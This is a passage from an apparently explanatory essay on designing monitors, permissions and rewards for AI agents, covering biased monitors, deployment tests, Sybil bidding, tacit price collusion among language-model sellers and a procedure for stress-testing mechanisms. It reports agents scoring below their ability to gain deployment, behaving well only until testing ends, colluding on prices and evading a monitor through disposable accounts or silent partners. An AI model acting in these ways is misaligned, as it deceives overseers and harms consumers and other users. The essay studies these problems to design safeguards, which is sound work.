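More power always suits the monitor, but not always the designer. The table shows the designer's average loss when the monitor's bias is 0.1.

| Monitor's power | Agent is unbiased | Agent's bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0 | 0.090 |
| Permissions | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

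A monitor that controls rewards charges the agent 2(*b* − *w*) per unit of action, where *b* is the agent's bias and *w* is the monitor's. The agent then chooses θ + *w*, so the monitor's bias replaces the agent's. If the agent is either unbiased or has bias *b*, approval is best when the chance that it is biased is below 9%, permissions are best between 9% and 12%, and rewards are best above 12%.

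The designer can do better by limiting which reward schedules the monitor can choose. In Bergemann and colleagues' solution, the monitor reports the agent's bias. For actions between 0 and 1, the agent pays twice the reported bias per unit. The schedule also allows two extreme actions, with rewards that tempt the agent only if the report is wrong. If the monitor's bias is at most 0.1 in either direction, the extreme actions can be 1.6 and −0.6.

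Suppose the agent's bias is 0.3 and the monitor wants the action to be θ + 0.1. To get that action, the monitor would have to report a bias of 0.2. The agent would then choose θ + 0.1 when θ is below 0.9 but jump to 1.6 when θ is higher. The monitor's average loss would be 0.030, compared with 0.010 from reporting honestly, so it reports the true bias and the agent chooses θ. The designer needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's bias.

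This assumes that the monitor makes no mistakes. If it reports 0.2 by accident, the agent still chooses 1.6 in a tenth of cases, and the designer's average loss is 0.051. The special rewards for extreme actions, which deter the monitor from lying, make its mistakes more harmful. Without those rewards, and with the charge applied to all actions, the same mistake would cause a loss of only 0.010.

### What the results require

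In all these examples, the designer commits to the rules before the agents report. Otherwise, an able agent might accept a small computing budget for a reward of 6 and then not receive the reward. An agent that expects this will hide its ability. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) finds that without commitment, testing an AI helps only if the AI has imperfect recall. An agent that always knows when testing has ended can behave well until then and misbehave afterwards.

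Whether rewards are free to give matters more in some of the examples than in others. Two agents with biases of 0.3 and −0.3 differ by only 0.06 in equilibrium, so each pays a charge of 0.016. By contrast, the designer owes a reward of 6 every time an able agent admits its high ability. This costs nothing in training, where the reward is only a number, but a designer who has to pay a deployer may prefer to accept some underperformance.

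The results also assume the designer knows roughly what form the biases take. A cap, for example, restrains an agent that wants to do too much but not one that wants to do too little. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) shows that a designer who knows the direction of the bias but not its size, and who wants to limit the worst case, should set permissions as if the bias were the largest possible. This also protects against every smaller bias, but it gives less biased agents less freedom than they could use well.

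With several agents, the designer also relies on what the agents believe about one another. When rewards are coupled, each agent has to infer the other's bias from its own and predict how the other will respond. Bergemann and colleagues treat this degree of strategic reasoning as a benchmark and acknowledge that current AI agents may fall short of it.

### Monitoring over time

In Bergemann and colleagues' framework, agents report once and act once. Guoqiang Tian's *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* extends the framework to agents that report and act repeatedly while their goals, abilities and information change. An agent's current actions affect its later permissions, so future access works as a reward or a penalty.

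Tian separates how much a monitor can detect from how the designer uses the findings. Better detection never hurts a designer who can ignore the results, but acting on every result can. In one example, an agent takes a test before a deployment decision, and a higher score makes deployment less likely. Scoring below its ability has a cost for the agent, equal to half the square of the shortfall. Its best shortfall is

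δ*B*ων,

where *B* is the value of deployment to the agent, δ is the weight it gives to the future, ω is the probability that the designer uses the score, and ν is how much each point of a used score lowers the chance of deployment.

Suppose the agent's ability is 0.8, *B* is 1, δ is 0.9 and ν is 0.5. If the designer always uses the score, the agent scores 0.35, which is 0.45 below its ability. If the designer uses the score one time in five, the agent scores 0.71. If the designer never uses it, the agent scores 0.8, but then the test has no effect on deployment.

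A designer who knows these values can add 0.45 back to the score, because every agent with an ability above 0.45 scores below its ability by that amount. The correction fails if agents differ in how much they value deployment. A score of 0.35 could then come from an agent with an ability of 0.8 that wants to be deployed, or from one with an ability of 0.35 that doesn't care about deployment.

The desire for deployment, which makes agents hide their ability in the first example, can also encourage them to perform well. In another of Tian's examples, two agents compete for one deployment, and scoring higher than the other improves an agent's chances. If each extra point raises the chance by 0.5 and the other values stay the same, each agent performs at a level of 0.45 without any immediate reward.

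Telling agents everything the monitor finds can also be a mistake. Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and the agent gains 0.5 by pursuing a good one and loses 1 by pursuing a bad one. The designer always wants the agent to go ahead. If the designer reveals the monitor's finding, the agent goes ahead half the time. If the designer instead recommends every good project and half of the bad ones, without saying which are which, the agent has no reason to disobey and goes ahead 75% of the time.

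Tian's model also gives a reason to widen an agent's permissions in stages. The designer initially gives most agents less control than would be ideal, to limit what they gain from their private information. This restriction fades as the agent's initial type becomes less relevant. If 80% of the type carries over from each period to the next, the restriction falls to about a third of its original size after five periods. Tian also finds a separate restriction that doesn't necessarily fade when the designer can't reward good actions strongly enough.

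### Who can change the rules

An article on the economics blog Knowledge Problem criticises Bergemann and colleagues' model as static. In the model, the designer evaluates an agent once and then lets it run, with nothing to correct the system if the evaluation was wrong. The article proposes adding feedback, as in electricity markets where household devices bid for power every few minutes. When too many devices bid for power, the price rises and demand falls. In a year-long trial with more than a hundred households, those on real-time prices saved 27% on their bills and cut peak demand by 15 to 17%.

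Bergemann and colleagues had already named dynamics as future work. They note that their model can treat a whole sequence of actions as one choice, although this makes the best mechanism harder to find. The electricity market is also an easier case than the one they study, because its price responds to a load that meters can measure, whereas an agent that hides its actions may not move any price.

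The article also objects that the model gives the designer fixed beliefs and doesn't specify who may revise the rules when conditions change. Tian's extension addresses only part of this objection. It lets the rules respond to what happens, but the designer still commits at the start to how they will respond.

Freedom to revise the rules also weakens the promises that make honesty worthwhile. An able agent has less reason to reveal its abilities if the designer can later tighten its permissions. The designer can reduce this problem by announcing in advance which findings will change the rules and how, but only for events it can foresee.

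## Moving a mechanism from simulation to deployed agents

In a simulation, the researcher decides which agents exist, what they can do and whether they pay what they owe, but none of this is guaranteed in deployment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, February 2025) reviewed methods in which a designer, or the agents themselves, use incentives such as transfers to encourage cooperation. It found that the methods worked only for fairly simple reinforcement learning agents, and that there had not yet been "any real transfer of these ideas to LLM agents" or to real-world domains with the infrastructure to monitor agents and give them incentives.

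The first half of that judgement is now out of date, at least in the laboratory. The experiments with contracts and mediators in CoopEval, code contracts in the fishing game and peer reports in Ye and Steinhardt's marketing environment all used language models. The second half has changed less, because those experiments took place in closed simulations, although companies have begun to build the infrastructure.

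### What deployed systems can observe, express and enforce

Payment systems have attracted the largest companies. In November 2026, Visa launched a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for AI agents. *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes how the company uses payment credentials to verify an agent's identity. Mastercard wants shopping agents to pay with tokens, which are stand-in numbers for the consumer's chosen card, according to *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (PYMNTS, 2026). Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are also trying to make their agent protocols work together (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*).

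A card payment doesn't normally show what the consumer asked the agent to buy. EMVCo, which sets technical standards for cards, is developing a way for the parties to a payment to see this, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Such systems could help collect the fine of 1.5 in the database contract, but not decide who owes it, because payment records don't show queries.

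Contract frameworks come closer to describing an agent's work. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) begins with two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days before anyone noticed, which cost $47,000. Its contracts specify an agent's inputs, outputs, permitted tools, budgets, time limit, success criteria and the conditions that end the job. An agent that delegates work must divide its own budget. If it has 100,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and gives two sub-agents 60,000 and 30,000, it has 10,000 left for itself.

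When an agent exhausts any of its budgets, the contract ends in violation and the system stops the agent. Ye and Tan chose this form of enforcement because language-model agents usually exist for a single task and so can't be punished later. Instructions alone are not enough, since earlier research found that models often exceed tight token budgets. In one of Ye and Tan's experiments, contracts cut token use by 90%. None of the eight major agent frameworks they surveyed had an equivalent, although all eight could limit running time and the number of iterations.

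These contracts control what an agent consumes, which is only part of how it affects others. The success criteria can also leave gaps, because an agent succeeds if the weights of the criteria it meets add up to at least a threshold. If passing the tests has a weight of 0.8, documenting the code has a weight of 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8, the agent can skip the documentation and still succeed. Stopping an agent is a limited penalty too, because the agent loses at most the value of the job.

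Marketplaces for agents are less developed. France's competition authority found in its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) that agents in France could recommend products but not yet handle purchases, and that leading agents were turning into platforms through which users reach other companies' services. The AI Disclosures Project's *Missing Mechanisms for the Human+AI Economy* (2026) lists an unfinished marketplace that would pay authors for skills that measurably improve agents. These payments, like the miner's bonus, would depend on a visible result.

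The table shows what each kind of system could contribute to a mechanism. The marketplace entries assume an operator that handles both listings and payments.

| System | What it can observe | What its rules can express | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment and identity systems | The amount, the payee and the credential used | Who may pay; in future, what the consumer authorised | It can refuse a payment |
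| Contract frameworks | Tokens, calls, cost, time and any result that software can test | Budgets, deadlines, permitted tools and success criteria | It can stop the agent |
| Marketplaces | Listings and sales on the platform | Prices and conditions of sale | It can withhold payment or remove a seller |

None of them can detect careless work that passes the tests, or a deal that agents make elsewhere. A payment credential is some evidence of who is behind an agent, but one deployer can hold several credentials.

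### One bidder under two names

Classical mechanism design treats every reported identity as a separate agent. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) points out that this assumption fails in decentralised digital systems, where one person can create any number of identities at almost no cost. Using multiple identities to manipulate a system is called a Sybil attack.

Suppose the owner of a computer sells a morning block and an evening block under the VCG rule, which charges each winner for the loss its presence causes the others. Bidder A values the pair at 10 and bidder B values it at 8. A single block is worth nothing to either. If both bid honestly, A wins and pays 8, because B would have won the pair if A had stayed away.

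Now B enters as two bidders, B1 and B2. B1 offers 9 for the morning and B2 offers 9 for the evening. The rule then works as follows:

1. The two offers add up to 18, which is more than A's 10, so B1 and B2 win.
2. Without B1, the best choice would be to give both blocks to A, for a value of 10. With B1 present, the other bidders get a value of 9, all of it B2's. B1 therefore pays 10 − 9 = 1.
3. By the same calculation, B2 pays 1.

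B pays a total of 2 for a pair of blocks it values at 8, so it gains 6. The owner receives 2 instead of 8, and welfare falls from 10 to 8 because the blocks go to the bidder that values them less.

The trick works because each false offer lowers the price of the other. If B1 and B2 offered 10 each, they would pay nothing, so even a bidder that valued the pair at 1 could win it over A. The trick depends on A wanting the blocks only as a pair. If A valued each block separately at 5, B1 and B2 would pay 5 each, and B would lose 2. B also risks overpaying, because if A also bids under two names and offers 9 for each block, the winner of a block pays 9. Honesty is therefore no longer a dominant strategy, since B's best bid depends on what it expects A to do.

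The owner could charge for each extra identity. B can never gain more than 8 by splitting, so a charge above 8 would deter it. But a deployer with honest reasons to run two agents would also have to pay. Checking who is behind each agent avoids this charge but can be difficult. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites security researchers who studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or one for every 88. A mechanism that gives each agent a vote or a fresh reputation would give people who run many agents far more influence than others, even if they intend no attack.

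Several of the earlier mechanisms are vulnerable to false names. Under EscRepVote, an agent could escape a low score by opening a new account. In the fishing game, any three of the five agents can adopt a contract, so a deployer that controls three can impose a contract on the other two. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) lists studies of false names in many other settings, including voting, matching and file sharing.

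Even perfect identity checks would not protect the auction from collusion. Suppose B1 and B2 are separate firms, each of which values its block at 4. If they bid honestly, their bids total 8, which is too low to beat A. If they agree to bid 9 each, both win, and each pays 1 and gains 3. No money passes between them, so a payment record would show nothing unusual.

### High prices that nobody arranged

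Agents may be able to collude without agreeing to. Hammond and colleagues describe collusion as secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, which is explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they don't. The best evidence on tacit collusion between AI agents comes from experiments in which they set prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the term "autonomous algorithmic collusion" for algorithms reaching prices above the competitive level although nobody designed them to collude.

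Fish and colleagues' *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) was the first major experiment of this kind with language models. Two GPT-4 agents, told to maximise long-run profit, set prices for 300 periods. They couldn't communicate and their prompts didn't mention coordination, yet they quickly reached high prices. Their written plans often mentioned avoiding a price war. Seemingly harmless changes to the prompts affected how high the prices went.

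Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, extended the experiment to four sellers and mixed models from four companies. Each unit costs 1 to supply. If every seller sets its most profitable price for a single round given the others' prices, the price is 1.33 and each seller earns 0.08 per period. If they acted as a monopoly, they would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 each. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34, and the others earn 0.08 each. The sellers therefore face a social dilemma in which high prices are the cooperative outcome.

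Each agent saw the last 20 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude agents captured 79% of the possible gain from acting as a monopoly, Gemini agents 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents captured none of it because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove customers away, not because they were competing. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so the figures may not apply to stronger models.

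Mixing models did not reliably prevent collusion. Mixed markets with Gemini were more collusive than the corresponding single-model markets, and those with Claude were less so. Only markets with one seller from each company were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Two GPT sellers were enough to stop prices from settling.

How a company deploys a model also matters. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a more competitive market, in which the cheapest seller makes all the sales. Standard learning algorithms mostly end up charging close to cost there. Language models kept prices high against copies of themselves when they chose a new price every period after reading the full price history, including their rivals' prices. When they instead saw summaries and chose a spread of prices for the next 25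 periods, prices moved towards the competitive level. An auditor who checked only the model and the prompt could therefore miss what kept prices high.

Simpler pricing software has had similar effects outside the laboratory. According to Hammond and colleagues, margins at German petrol stations in local markets with two competitors rose by 28% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Lee notes that margins rose only when both stations had done so.

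### What the law covers

US antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and it treats price-fixing agreements between competitors as illegal in themselves. Setting similar prices is not enough to break the law, because competitors may do so independently.

The leading recent decision is the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026). Guests of Atlantic City casino hotels alleged that the hotels sent private data on prices and occupancy to the same pricing software and followed its recommendations 90% of the time. A lower court dismissed the case because it found that the guests hadn't alleged any agreement between the hotels. In July 2026, the appeals court reversed the dismissal, which allows the case to continue but doesn't establish that the hotels colluded. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) calls it the first federal appellate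 ruling to let such a claim proceed. Less than a year earlier, the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about hotels in Las Vegas.

Courts seem to be settling on a test for claims about pricing software. According to Holland & Knight (2026), a claim can survive an early motion to dismiss if it alleges that competitors gave the software company sensitive private data, which the company pooled to recommend prices. Without pooled data, courts are likely to dismiss the claim. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) adds that in a criminal case, the government would have to prove an agreement beyond a reasonable doubt.

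California's law goes further in that, since January 2026, it has covered any pricing tool that has at least two users and relies on competitors' data, even if that data is public, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (2026). But it prohibits using such a tool only if the use is part of an agreement or if someone coerces users into following the tool's recommendations.

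Lee's sellers would probably fall outside all these rules, since each runs its own agent, shares no private data and has no contact with the others. Gauci, in *When Prices Align and No One Has Spoken*, reaches the same conclusion about EU law, which requires an agreement or a concerted practice. On this view, better evidence would not help, because the conduct isn't an offence. An assistant attorney general in Utah also expects fully autonomous tacit collusion to be hard to tackle under existing US law (May, 2026, *Fully automated collusion out of US antitrust laws' reach, Utah enforcer says*). *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (2026) disagrees, arguing that the law tolerates tacit collusion between people for reasons that don't apply to algorithms.

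### Why collusion is hard to define and prove

A marketplace can set stricter rules than the law does, but it has to specify what they forbid. To limit prices, it needs to know sellers' costs. In Lee's market, where each unit costs 1 to supply, a price of 1.70 is about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels, but it would be the competitive price if each unit cost about 1.37. A ban on reacting to rivals' prices would prevent sellers from matching a discount.

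A general instruction not to collude leaves each agent to decide what counts as collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' *Institutional AI* (2026) compared such an instruction with external enforcement in markets where pairs of agents chose how much to produce. According to Lee, enforcement reduced collusion but the instruction didn't.

Collusion is hard to prove even with a full record of what the agents wrote. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models and concluded that monitoring their stated reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard on its own. A designer can test for collusion in a copy of the market by making one seller cut its price. If the others punish the cut and then return to the high price, this suggests the threat of punishment was holding the price up. But in Lee's settled markets, Gemini responded to a new undercut by cutting its own price only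 about one time in five, so a few trials could easily miss its response.

Deciding which seller is responsible is no easier. In mixed markets, Gemini raised prices the most, but DeepSeek and Claude collected more of the gain by charging slightly less. A fine on the seller that raised prices the most would fall on Gemini, while a fine in proportion to profit would fall mostly on DeepSeek. Both may have only responded to public prices.

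Rules about data are easier to write. Under a November 2025 settlement with the US Justice Department, the rental software company RealPage may use only rental data at least twelve months old and may not report prices for areas smaller than a state. In the speech *Old Crime, New Code*, Glad, the department's head of criminal antitrust enforcement, presents these terms as a way to target shared private information without banning pricing software. An auditor can check the age of data without knowing what a competitive rent would be. However, agents that watch one another's public prices don't need private data to coordinate.

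Restricting what agents see can also conflict with the rest of the mechanism, because repetition and reputation work by letting agents see what others did and respond to it. But that information can also help sellers keep prices high.

### Judging a proposed deployment

A designer who wants to use a mechanism with real agents can judge it in six steps:

1. List every action that affects welfare, including its effect on people outside the mechanism. The four sellers' combined payoff is highest when they collude, so a designer who left out their customers would count collusion as a success.
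2. Mark which of these actions are contractible, and note who controls the evidence for each.
3. Measure how often the monitor flags each violation, how often it flags innocent agents and how often it identifies the right agent.
4. Find out how much the designer can actually collect, from whom, and whether the money will still be there when the fine is due.
5. Check what a deployer could gain by using several identities, or by making a deal outside the mechanism.
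6. Train agents to exploit the rules, and compare welfare with and without the mechanism.

Suppose ten agents share the database and its owner proposes a fine of 2 for overloading it. The monitor relies on query counts and, when these are unclear, on reports from other agents. Each of the following strategies gains an agent 1 per hour. The expected penalty is the increase in the agent's chance of being fined multiplied by the amount the owner can collect.

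| Strategy | Increase in the chance of a fine | Amount the owner can collect | Expected penalty | Profitable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send too many queries | 75 points | 2 | 1.50 | No |
| Send fewer but heavier queries | 10 points | 2 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Send too many queries from a disposable account | 75 points | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Flood while a partner agrees to stay silent | 30 points | 2 | 0.60 | Yes |

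The contract deters only the violation its author had in mind. The owner could measure computing time instead of counting queries, require a deposit of 2 before an account's first query, and audit some hours at random whether or not anyone files a report. If new tests show that heavier queries now raise the chance of a fine by 60 points and silent partners' floods raise it by 55, the expected penalties become 1.20 and 1.10. The deposit raises the penalty for using a disposable account to 1.50. All four strategies then lose money, though the last only by a small margin.

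The sixth step matters most because the calculation covers only strategies the owner has thought of. The owner should reward test agents for their payoff after fines and let them do anything deployed agents could, such as opening accounts, exchanging messages and choosing when to send queries. Some should train alone among honest agents, and others in groups that share a deployer. The owner also needs to test models from several companies, both separately and together, with the same instructions and data as in deployment. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026, according to the Autorité de la concurrence, so their models are the obvious ones to include.

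CoopEval and Ye and Steinhardt's experiments don't replace this test, because neither trained agents to beat the rules.

Mechanisms should be compared by their welfare under attack. In the two-agent game, suppose the contract gives a welfare of −2.1 with ordinary agents and −3.2 with trained exploiters, after subtracting the welfare lost to monitoring. A simple cap on queries gives −2.5 in both cases, and having no rules gives −4. The contract does best in tests with ordinary agents, but the cap gives higher welfare on average if the chance of meeting exploiters is above about 36%. The cap is therefore safer unless the owner is confident that exploiters will be rarer than that.

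The owner should not deploy the mechanism if trained agents keep finding ways to gain by harming others after each repair. Welfare lower than it would be without any rules is also a reason to stop, even if most agents comply. The owner should also stop if they can't measure the detection rate for a serious violation or collect a large enough penalty for it. In that case, the owner should remove the action or keep a person in charge of it.

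Passing the test does not rule out an exploit. If none of 60 independent training runs finds one, the true success rate could still be as high as 5%. Once one deployed agent succeeds, others may copy it, as most of Vaid's agents did after seeing a cheat accepted. The first deployment should therefore be a pilot with few agents, small sums and a limit on how much anyone can lose. Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well simulations match real deployments, and the pilot can provide one if the owner writes down the expected flag rates, payments and welfare in advance. If results fall outside the expected range, the owner should pause the pilot and find out why before adding more agents.
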